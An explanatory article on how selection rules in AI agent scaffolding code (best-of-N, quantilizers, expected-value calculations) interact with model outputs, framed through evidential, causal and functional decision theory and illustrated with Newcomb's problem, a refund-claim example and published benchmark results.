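# Decision rules written in an AI agent's scaffolding code, and the decision theory of the combined system

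## Scaffolds, selection rules and decision theories

Many AI agents combine a large language model with an ordinary program called a scaffold or harness. The model is a neural network that produces text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The scaffold sends text to the model, reads the reply and carries out actions such as running a command or sending an email. Together they form a hybrid system, whose choice of action can depend partly on the weights and partly on a few lines of the scaffold's code.

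Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose. Three rival theories (evidential, causal and functional) recommend the same action in most everyday situations. They can disagree when an action carries information about something it does not cause, such as an earlier prediction of that action. People seldom meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors of their behaviour, but AI systems may meet both because other agents can copy or inspect their source code and weights, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023).

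### One step of a scaffolded agent

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Claude at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and their 2023 paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describes how such a system acts. The scaffold first sends the model a prompt that states the goal and lists the kinds of action available. The model may write out some reasoning, and then it writes an action to take. The scaffold parses this text into a command the computer can run, and executes it. It then appends the reasoning, the action and the outcome to the prompt, and the next step begins from the longer prompt.

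*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) describes the same loop as three procedures. The first builds the context, which is everything the model sees at that step, from the current state. The model then samples a response from its distribution given that context. The second procedure executes the response and updates the state, and the third decides whether to stop. The paper defines the agent as the model and harness together, so a test score also applies to the pair.

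In this basic loop the model writes one action and the code runs it. Many scaffolds add a stage between parsing and execution, in which the code gathers several possible actions and chooses among them. For example, suppose a customer-service agent has to answer a complaint. The scaffold calls the model five times with the same prompt, and three replies propose a voucher while two propose a full refund. Another call to the model rates the voucher 6 out of 10 and the refund 8. The customer gets a refund if the code takes the highest-rated proposal, but a voucher if it takes the most frequent one.

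That example contains the three parts of any such decision:

- Candidates are the possible actions put forward. The model may supply them through repeated sampling, or the code may hold a fixed list.
- Scores are the numbers or ranks that a scorer, usually a model call, attaches to the candidates.
- The selection rule is the code that turns candidates and scores into one action.

The selection rule is pure code, but the scores depend on both the wording of the question, which the scaffold supplies, and the model's weights, which produce the answer. Definitions of the scaffold differ slightly in the literature. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, include every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output, along with the system prompt, the fixed text that begins every model call. Wang and colleagues include auxiliary model calls, such as one that summarises old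 history, in the harness procedure that updates the state. A scorer would therefore count as model output under the first definition and as part of the harness under the second. Scaffold code is also not always written by a person, since in Hebbar and colleagues' system a language model rewrites another agent's scaffold and retrains its weights.

A compact formula for the whole arrangement appears in Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the policy of the hybrid system is

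π_overall(a | s) = f( π_LLM(a | s), π_scaffold(a | s) )

Here a is an action (a tool call, a reasoning step or a final answer) and s is the state, made up of the task prompt and the history so far. π_LLM is the model's token-by-token choices, and π_scaffold is the scaffold's contribution, which consists of prompting strategy, routing of tool calls, memory and orchestration. The tools themselves count as part of the environment.

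The formula does not specify f. In the two scaffolds that Ríos-García and colleagues tested, the model writes its tool call either within a stream of reasoning or in a structured format, and the code executes it. Neither design, as they describe it, compares rival candidates, so f does little more than pass the model's action through. A selection rule can change how often the system takes each action, even when the model's weights stay the same. Suppose the customer-service model proposes a refund with probability 0.4 on each call and a voucher otherwise, and the scorer always prefers the refund. With one call, the system refunds 40% of the time. With five calls and a highest-score rule, it refunds unless all five replies propose vouchers, so it refunds 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, of the time. With five calls and a majority rule, it refunds about 32% of the time.

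### Expected utility and three ways to compute it

The most familiar selection rule in theory is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome, if a) × U(outcome)

Beliefs and aims enter this sum separately, so a system can get one right and the other wrong. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) starts from the observation that a model may judge a likelihood well and still choose badly, because high stakes distort its belief or because it misapplies the consequences. In the experiments, each model first states its belief with no decision attached, then makes decisions that rest on the same evidence but differ in their stakes and phrasing.

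*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) explains when the words "if a" in the formula are unambiguous. A chess program affects its environment only through its moves, and the environment holds no other information about the program, so the probability of an outcome given a move has one obvious meaning. If the environment does contain information about the agent, such as a prediction or a copy of it, the same action can both change the world and be evidence about how the world already is. The formula must then also specify which probabilities to use.

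Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. An evidential agent maximises

E[U | a]

the expected utility given the news that it has chosen a. MacDermott and colleagues sum this up as choosing the action with the best news value.

Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the news with an intervention:

E[U | do(a)]

The do operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets the action to a as if from outside, which changes only what the action causes and leaves all other probabilities as they were. Everitt and colleagues formalize the contrast between evidential and causal agents using a hidden state h, a fact that the agent cannot observe and does not affect. An evidential agent weights each possible h by P(h | a), and a causal agent weights it by P(h). If the action carries no information about h, the weights are equal and the recommendations are the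 same.

Functional decision theory (FDT) comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and the same function can run in more than one place. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. If F is the output of the agent's decision function, a functional agent maximises

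E[U | do(F = a)]

and lets the change reach every place where something computes or accurately models that function. The formula has no term for what the agent has observed, because the agent chooses how the function responds to each possible observation. The theory also has an unpaid debt. Pearl showed how to recover causal structure from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for dependence on a function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and MacDermott and colleagues make the same complaint: nobody can yet say, even in principle, how a functional agent would find out what it needs to know.

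All three definitions cover a single choice; Everitt and colleagues extend the evidential and causal ones to sequences of actions.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick first published the standard test case in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that the agent would take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

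An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about the guess. If it takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.9:

one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

If it takes both, the opaque box is full with probability 0.1:

two boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

So the evidential agent takes one box. A causal agent reasons that the money is already in place. Let q be its credence that the opaque box is full. Since the choice cannot alter q, the same q goes into both lines:

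one box: q × 1,000,000

two boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two boxes come out better by exactly 1,000, whether q is 0.01 or 0.99.

A functional agent reaches the same figures as the evidential agent, 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two, but by different reasoning. The predictor guesses well because it has a good model of the agent's decision function. If the agent imagines that function returning "two boxes", it must also imagine the predictor's model returning "two boxes" nine times in ten, which leaves the opaque box empty. The functional agent therefore takes one box, without supposing that its choice affects the past.

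The theories can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If its accuracy is p, taking one box has the higher evidential value when p × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which is true when p is above 0.5005. Everitt and colleagues argue on these grounds that problems with this structure are fairly common, since employers guess whom to trust and parents guess what their children intend. A predictor of an AI system may even have the system's source code. Problems in which an action is evidence about something it does not cause are called Newcomb-like.

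Philosophers disagree about which answer is right. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% one. The dominance argument for taking both boxes is that together they hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever it contains. One-boxers point out that people who take one box tend to leave rich. Causal theorists such as James Joyce reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and one can indeed invent a predictor that rewards any silly habit, including always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor rewards a method of reasoning, whereas the reward in Newcomb's problem depends only on which choice the predictor expects the agent to make. That distinction seems fair, though it won't persuade anyone who thinks the box's already fixed contents should settle the matter.

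Functional and evidential agents choose differently when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An evidential agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice gives no further evidence about what they contain. A causal agent also takes both, while a functional agent takes only the large one. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that, at 99% accuracy, an agent who would take both averages $11,000, since it nearly always finds the large box empty. An agent bound in advance to take only the large box when it is full averages $990,010.

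### The toxoplasmosis problem

Newcomb's problem makes EDT look good, but a medical case makes it look bad. In the older version, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, in an imaginary world where smoking itself is harmless. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) uses a parasite instead, because everyone knows that smoking does cause cancer. In this hypothetical, toxoplasmosis makes people fond of cats and also makes some of them ill, while being fond of cats is pleasant and harms nobody. Everitt and colleagues turn the case into a single act, in which the agent is offered a kitten and chooses whether to pet it.

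Let petting be worth 100 and illness cost 10,000. Among people who pet the kitten 20% are ill, and among those who refrain 5%. A third of people pet it, so the overall rate is 10%. (The figures are only for illustration.) The evidential agent uses the rate for people who act as it does:

pet: 100 − 0.20 × 10,000 = −1,900

refrain: −0.05 × 10,000 = −500

The evidential agent refrains, losing a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. By Altair's algebra, it pets the kitten only if the value of the pleasure, divided by the harm of the illness, exceeds the difference between the two illness rates. Here the ratio is 0.01 and the difference is 0.15. The causal agent uses a 10% illness rate whether or not it pets the kitten, so it gets −900 for petting and −1,000 for refraining, and it pets the kitten. It would do so at any illness rate. The functional agent also pets the kitten, because the parasite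 does not compute or model anybody's decision function, so supposing that the function had a different output does not change whether the agent is infected.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this difference between predictor and disease with a thought experiment about binding promises. If a causal agent is offered a contract, before the prediction, that commits it to taking one box, it will sign because signing causes a better prediction. In the lesion case, it will decline a contract never to smoke, because signing has no effect on the lesion.

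The medical case is a weaker objection to EDT than it looks. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the "tickle defence", which holds that an agent who notices its own urge to pet the kitten already has the bad news, and that petting the kitten adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. They call the smoking version badly confused and advise philosophers to drop it, partly because its statistics could not hold in a population of evidential agents, none of whom would smoke.

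The replacement case is a blackmail letter. A reliable predictor knows whether a house has termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000, and sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: the house is clean and the owner will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and the owner will not pay. An owner who follows evidential decision theory and receives the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays, even if they know their own urges perfectly. Owners who follow causal or functional decision theory refuse, because paying does not remove termites.

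### One selection rule, three theories

A hybrid system could face these problems with a one-line selection rule that runs the candidate with the highest score. The table shows the scores the rule receives when the probabilities used to compute them follow each theory. In the causal row, q is 0.5.

| Probabilities behind the scores | One box | Two boxes | Pet | Refrain | Actions selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
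| Evidential | 900,000 | 101,000 | −1,900 | −500 | one box; refrain |
| Causal | 500,000 | 501,000 | −900 | −1,000 | two boxes; pet |
| Functional | 900,000 | 101,000 | −900 | −1,000 | one box; pet |

The line of code is the same in every row. This selection rule specifies what the code does with the numbers, while a decision theory concerns which probabilities those numbers express. Altair makes a similar point about the theories, which share one maximising calculation but differ in the probabilities used in it. An engineer who writes "choose the highest expected value" has therefore not yet chosen between EDT, CDT and FDT.

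Scaffolding code can determine the system's decision theory if it does more of the calculation. For example, if the code stores a causal graph and a table of probabilities and computes the effect of each intervention itself, it implements CDT. Often, though, the scorer returns a single number for each candidate. The decision theory behind that number, if there is a consistent one, then depends on the model's weights and the wording of the scoring prompt. A rule that counts votes uses no outcome probabilities, so it is unclear what would make it evidential or causal.

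Functional decision theory adds another difficulty because it requires someone to specify which function the system computes. The customer-service agent described earlier calls the model five times and uses a highest-score rule. The model proposes a voucher 60% of the time, so a predictor that had a copy of the weights but didn't know about the scaffold would predict a voucher. But the whole system gives a refund in 92% of cases, so the function that matters to this customer is the one that the model and scaffold compute together.

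The decision theory of a hybrid system could belong to the code, the weights or the two together, or there may be none. The bare model's answer to Newcomb's problem does not settle which. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the name "Scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that a model's answers reveal how an agent built on it will behave, and argues that the assumption is strong and unsubstantiated. It holds only if behaviour stays the same across differences in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, and a scaffold greatly changes the scale and complexity of the inputs, to take just one of these. The choices of the whole system are better evidence, but they can also fit more than one theory. As the table shows, an evidential agent that uses the tickle defence takes both boxes and pets the kitten, exactly as a causal agent does,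 so even a complete record of choices in these two problems would not distinguish them. Saying that a system follows CDT therefore requires a criterion for attributing a decision theory, as well as a record of what the system did.

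## Sampling candidates and keeping the best-scored one

Best-of-N is the usual name for the highest-score rule in the customer-service example, which samples N replies to one prompt and keeps the top-rated one:

    candidates = [model(prompt) for i in range(N)]
    scores = [scorer(prompt, c) for c in candidates]
    return candidates[argmax(scores)]

Argmax gives the position of the largest number in a list. The scorer may be an exact check, such as a program that compares an answer with the known solution. It may also be a language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how good a reply is. Some scaffolds collect probabilities and utilities separately and compute the weighted sum in code, but plain best-of-N needs only one number per reply.

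The rule maximises only over the sampled replies, so a system can fail to take the action its scorer would rate highest because the model never generated it.

### Which options reach the scorer

Suppose the model produces a certain option with probability p on each call. All N calls miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so it appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the model takes only the opaque box in 98% of its replies and both boxes in the other 2%. The code samples eight replies (N = 8) and scores them by causal expected utility, which is always 1,000 higher for two-boxing. The system therefore two-boxes whenever at least one of the eight replies does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98⁸, or 14.9%. In the other 85.1% of runs it one-boxes, even though its scorer rates two-boxing higher. If the code instead lists both options itself and has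 each one scored, the system always two-boxes.

| Source of candidates | Two-boxing is available | System one-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 8 samples | 14.9% | 85.1% |
| 35 samples | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| 149 samples | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| Both options listed by the code | 100% | 0% |

The weights, the scorer and the argmax are identical in every row. In the reverse case, where the model two-boxes 98% of the time and the scorer is evidential, the system with N = 8 two-boxes in 85.1% of runs. The scorer would rate one-boxing 799,000 higher, but the size of that gap makes no difference in these runs because all eight candidates two-box and the code never scores one-boxing.

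Listing the options is only possible in some settings. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) notes that benchmarks set in simulated households or text adventures often supply the valid actions for each state. Chess and web navigation also have constrained actions, whereas a step of reasoning can be any text. A list can also leave out options the model might have suggested. If the customer-service code lists only "voucher" and "refund", the system will never send a replacement product.

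The formula assumes that the N calls are independent and that p is the right figure for the prompt at hand. If a scaffold always takes the model's most probable next word, the N replies are nearly identical and extra calls achieve nothing. An average p can also mislead when some prompts are much harder than others. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark on 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The 2% in the Newcomb example could also be an average over very different prompts. If the model two-boxed on every call for 2% of phrasings of the problem and never for the others, best-of-8 would two-box 2% of the time, not 14.9%.

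### A ceiling on how far selection can move the model

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact probability that best-of-N returns a given reply y, provided no two replies have the same score. Let F(y) be the chance that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. All N samples score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. The difference is the chance that y comes out on top:

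P_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Suppose the customer-service model now proposes a voucher in 60% of its replies, a refund in 38% and a transfer to a human manager in 2%. The scorer rates the transfer highest and the voucher lowest. With N = 5 the system offers a voucher with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. It gives a refund with probability 0.98⁵ − 0.6⁵, or 82.6%, and transfers the customer with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

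The transfer is now nearly five times as likely, and best-of-5 cannot increase a reply's probability more than fivefold. The system can return a reply only if at least one of the N calls produced it. Each call produces it with probability p, so the system returns it with probability at most N × p, regardless of the scorer.

Researchers often measure the overall shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Beirami and colleagues proved that ln N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers had used as the exact divergence for best-of-N, is only an upper bound, and a loose one when the model has few distinct replies. For the Newcomb example with N = 8, the bound is 1.20, while the actual divergence is about 0.18.

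The N-fold ceiling makes best-of-N similar to the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to a maximiser. MIRI's announcement of her paper, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the danger of maximisers with a system that maximises its stock-market winnings and whose utility function has no term for causing a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones until they account for a fraction q of the base probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its base probability.

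*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives this rule in closed form. Each option above the cut-off has its base probability divided by q, options exactly at the cut-off share the remaining probability, and options below it get zero. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so setting q = 1/N gives a limit of N times, the same as best-of-N.

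The two rules give nearly the same result in the Newcomb example. With q = 1/8, the quantilizer samples from the top 12.5% of the base distribution, which consists of all the two-boxing replies (2%) and enough one-boxing replies to fill the rest (10.5%). It therefore two-boxes 2/12.5, or 16%, of the time. Best-of-8 two-boxes 14.9% of the time because some batches contain more than one two-boxing reply and it can use only one of them.

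Such a ceiling is useful because it holds even when the scores are badly wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, where the pick is almost certainly sound. Suppose one reply in 10,000 would do serious damage, and the scorer rates it above everything else. Best-of-8 would return such a reply at most 8 times in 10,000, while a maximiser that scored every possible reply would choose it every time.

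But 8 in 10,000 is the figure for one step. Over 1,000 steps with the same risk, the chance of at least one damaging action is 55%. The guarantee also depends on the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy one would come from. A language model's own output is hardly a safe choice. The ceiling also no longer applies if the code lists the candidates, because a listed option reaches the scorer however rarely the model would have proposed it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects limits on optimisation of this kind to reduce performance too much to be worth it, because they restrict planning everywhere, not just where it is dangerous. With best-of-N, engineers already accept some of that loss, because each extra candidate means paying for another model call.

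### Why the winning score is too high

Scores contain errors, and taking the maximum favours candidates with large positive errors. Suppose ten candidates each have a true value of 0, and each score is the true value plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. Any single score is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. The average highest score is 0.85 with three candidates and 2.51 with a hundred. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

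The excess shrinks when the candidates really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the idea to systems in which a language model proposes changes to itself and keeps the one that measures best. Under a normal model of effects and errors, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected excess as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the average maximum of N standard normal draws (1.54 when N is 10), and h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Ten equally good candidates have h² = 0, so the winner's score is 1.54 too high. If the true values vary as much as the noise does, h² is 0.5 and σ is 1.41. The winner's score is then 1.09 too high, but the winner is truly 1.09 better than the average candidate. Smith and Winkler's simulations showed the same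 pattern, which still held after their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

An inflated winning score does no harm if the code only needs a ranking and every candidate's score is equally noisy. It does harm if the code compares the winning score with a fixed threshold, for example when it acts only if the best score is above zero. If a single change has a true effect of −e and is measured with noise of standard deviation e, then when its score is above zero, that score overstates the true effect by about 1.53e on average.

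Unequal noise is worse, because it changes which candidate wins. Suppose an ordinary reply is worth 0 and the scorer rates it exactly, while an unusual reply is worth −1 and its score has noise of standard deviation 2. The unusual reply wins 31% of the time. With ten such replies in the pool, one of them wins 97.5% of the time. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation. Noisier estimates move further, which can reorder the candidates. If all the scores are equally noisy and share one prior, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged.

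Noise also changes the Newcomb example, where a causal scorer separates the two options by only 1,000 on values near 500,000. If each score has a standard error of 10,000, or 2% of the value, the code two-boxes only 53% of the time when both options are listed, instead of always. When it scores eight sampled replies separately, it two-boxes in about 2.3% of runs, little more than the bare model does. A lone two-boxing reply has to outscore seven one-boxing replies, any of which may be scored too high by chance. The same noise would not change the choice under an evidential scorer, which separates the options by 799,000. The code can make the comparison fairer by scoring actions instead of replies. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) do something similar for mathematics problems in *Best-of-Majority*, grouping equivalent answers and averaging the scores within each group.

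### Accuracy as N grows

Mathematics benchmarks have answer keys, so researchers can measure how often the top-scored answer is right. If the scorer checks answers exactly, accuracy equals coverage, the chance that at least one of the N answers is correct. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) used OLMo-2 1B, a very small open model, to generate 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and best-of-32 with an exact checker was right 77.2% of the time.

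Hou then flipped the checker's verdicts at random. Best-of-32 fell to 53.1% with 10% of verdicts flipped, 28.7% with 30% flipped, and 21.1% with 50% flipped, which was no better than a single answer. A checker that tested only whether the answer had the required format did about as badly, at 21.3%.

Iyengar's formula accounts for most of this loss. Let p be the chance that one candidate is correct, τ the chance that the checker accepts a correct candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the code chooses at random among the accepted candidates, the chance of returning a correct answer is

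(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = a + f(1 − p)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the product approaches a/s, the proportion of accepted candidates that are correct. This upper limit is 70% for a question that the model solves 20.9% of the time and a checker with 10% of its verdicts flipped. Hou measured a lower figure, 53.1%, which is expected when questions differ in difficulty, because most accepted answers to the hardest questions are wrong.

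A learned scorer gives graded numbers instead of verdicts, and Iyengar derives a similar ceiling on its accuracy. As N grows, accuracy approaches the proportion of correct answers among the candidates with the very highest scores. That proportion can vary widely between tasks, even for the same scorer. Iyengar used answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and a scorer called Weaver, which combines several weaker verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the top-scored answer was right 86–93% of the time for N between 4 and 64, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Weaver's top choice was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a judge.

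Adding judges helps little when they share the same mistakes. In the MATH-500 data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Even software tests, which look like exact checks, pass some wrong programs, and they pass a larger share when a stronger model wrote the programs. Iyengar found that the original tests of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

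With some learned scorers, accuracy rises and then falls as the number of candidates N grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a reward model to choose among them. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and its error on a new answer measures how unusual that answer is.

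| Task | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder tasks, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model worked best. In one example, a long, neatly structured and wrong solution to a problem about laundry ranked near the top of 1,000 answers by reward, but 996th with the penalty subtracted.

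The formula for rare options explains the fall. Suppose the scorer is right about 99.9% of the model's output but gives the highest score to a bad reply that makes up the other 0.1%. Best-of-8 returns the bad reply 0.8% of the time, best-of-100 9.5% and best-of-2,000 86.5%. Di and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, the loss grows at least in proportion to the square root of N times the scorer's mean squared error, until it reaches a constant. In their experiments with answers from Qwen3-4B and a reward model built for mathematics, accuracy on AIME competition problems tended to fall as N rose from 100 to 2,000.

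Better scorers exist. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports a selector that chose wrongly in 3.1% of cases with 32 candidates per question, against 24.7% for taking the most common answer. The test included only questions with at least one right and one wrong candidate. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a trained verifier clearly beat the most common answer when there were few candidates and only matched it when there were more, though it used fewer tokens. *Selecting or Solving* (2026) found a narrower benefit on questions about video. Verification helped when the most common answer left room for improvement and the verifier was clearly stronger than the model and came from a different model family. When verification did not improve on the most common answer,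 having the verifier answer the question itself worked better and took less compute.

Most of these experiments used small open models, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's strongest systems. Designers of a scorer for real decisions also lack the answer keys these experiments had, so they may not notice that they have raised N past its best value.

Di and colleagues' remedy, best-of-majority, discards any answer whose share of the N samples is below a threshold, then picks the highest-scored answer among the rest. On MATH-500 with N = 500, it reached 87.4% at its best threshold, against 83.6% for best-of-N and 86.4% for choosing the most common answer. The filter removes rare answers that the scorer overrates, but it also removes rare answers that the scorer rates correctly. In the Newcomb example, 500 samples would almost certainly include some two-boxing replies, and the noise-free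 causal scorer would select one of them. Since these replies make up about 2% of the samples, a 5% threshold would remove them in nearly every run, and the system would go back to one-boxing.

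## Expected value calculated in code

Best-of-N gives each reply a single score that combines how likely a good result is with how much it is worth. A scaffold can instead ask the model only for separate estimates of the two and compute the weighted sum in code. The selection rule is then a short calculation that people can read and change.

### A refund claim

Suppose a customer-service agent is handling a refund claim, and the model estimates that the claim is valid with probability 0.7. The company puts the cost of refunding an invalid claim at 200 and of refusing a valid one at 400. Escalating to a person costs 80 whether or not the claim is valid.

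| Action | Cost if valid | Cost if invalid | Expected cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0 | 200 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 200 |
| Refuse | 400 | 0 | 0.7 × 400 = 280 | 400 |
| Escalate | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If the table of costs is stored as `costs` and the two probabilities as `p`, one line of Python picks the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the refund:

    choice = min(costs, key=lambda a: sum(p[s] * costs[a][s] for s in p))

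An engineer who cares more about bad outcomes than about averages can replace it with another line:

    choice = min(costs, key=lambda a: max(costs[a].values()))

This rule, known as minimax, picks the action whose worst-case cost is smallest, so the system escalates. The edit changes only the system's attitude to risk, leaving the weights, prompts and estimates the same, so no test of the model alone would reveal it.

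Minimax ignores the probabilities. It would escalate a claim that was 99.9% likely to be valid, although a refund would then cost only 0.2 on average. A milder edit squares each cost before averaging, which gives 12,000 for the refund and 6,400 for escalation, so the system again escalates. Unlike minimax, it would refund a claim that was 90% likely to be valid. The system still maximises expected utility, but its utility function gives large losses disproportionate weight.

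Both attitudes to risk can be reasonable. Over 1,000 independent claims like this one, refunding costs 60,000 in total, give or take 3,000, while escalating costs 80,000. A company with many small claims therefore has good reason to choose the lowest average cost. A company facing a single decision that could ruin it may prefer to limit the worst case. It can also forbid some actions. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) describes a decision function that picks the action with the highest utility among those feasible in the current context. Because the function is separate from the model calls, developers can trace a failure to the information gathered, the decision rule or the execution.

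Keeping beliefs and costs separate also records why the system acted. The same escalation could result from a belief of 0.5 with the costs above, or from a belief of 0.7 with a wrong refund costing 300. For this reason, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which infers a model's implicit utilities from its choices, also needs the model's stated probabilities.

To minimise expected cost, the code refuses the claim if the probability that it is valid is below 0.2, refunds it above 0.6 and escalates it in between. If escalation were impossible, the code would refund whenever the probability was above one third, because a wrong refusal costs twice as much as a wrong refund. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presents models with the same trade-off in three ways: as a threshold of 33%, as errors weighted two to one, and as a bet at 2:1 odds. Code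 would implement all three by comparing the probability with one third, and an expected-utility maximiser would treat them alike, so any difference in a model's choices comes from the wording.

The alternative is to put the rule in a prompt. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* instructs the model to calculate the expected value of each option and choose the better one. One example compares a certain loss of 50 with a 20% chance of losing 300, which has an expected value of −60. The model then has to do the calculation correctly and act on the result every time.

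### Building the table from text

In the refund example, people wrote down the states and the costs. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to produce both from a text description. The user gives the system a goal, a list of actions and some background. In one example, a farmer wants to plant the fruit that will bring in the most revenue, and the background is a US Department of Agriculture report with price and yield statistics. The scaffold then takes four steps.

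1. The model names k unknown factors that affect the goal and suggests a few plausible values for each. A state consists of one value for every factor, so five factors with three values each give 3⁵, or 243, states.
2. For each value, the model chooses one of six phrases, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The code converts each phrase to a number and rescales the numbers so that they sum to 1 for each factor. It then multiplies across factors to get the probability of a state.
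3. The code draws a sample of states from this forecast and pairs each one with every action. The model ranks the pairs in overlapping batches. From the rankings, the code fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each pair i a utility u_i such that the chance of ranking i above j is e^(u_i) / (e^(u_i) + e^(u_j)).
4. The code averages the utilities of each action over the sampled states and returns the action with the highest average.

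The last step uses the formula

U_C(a) ≈ (1/|S|) × Σ U(θ, a), summed over the states θ in the sample S

where C is the background text. A plain average is enough because likely states turn up more often in the sample. The forecast depends on C but not on the action a, which would matter in a Newcomb-like problem.

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 farming problems, one for each set of two or more of seven fruits, and on 120 problems about which stock to buy for December 2023. With GPT-4 and 64 samples per action, DeLLMa picked the best fruit 73.3% of the time and the best stock 64.2% of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly. Random guessing would score about 30% on the farming problems.

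The 120 fruit problems are less evidence than they seem, because they all depend on the same seven revenues from one year. A system that picked the most profitable fruit whenever it was an option would get 63 of them right, even if it had no information about the other six. The stock problems likewise depend on one month's returns for seven stocks.

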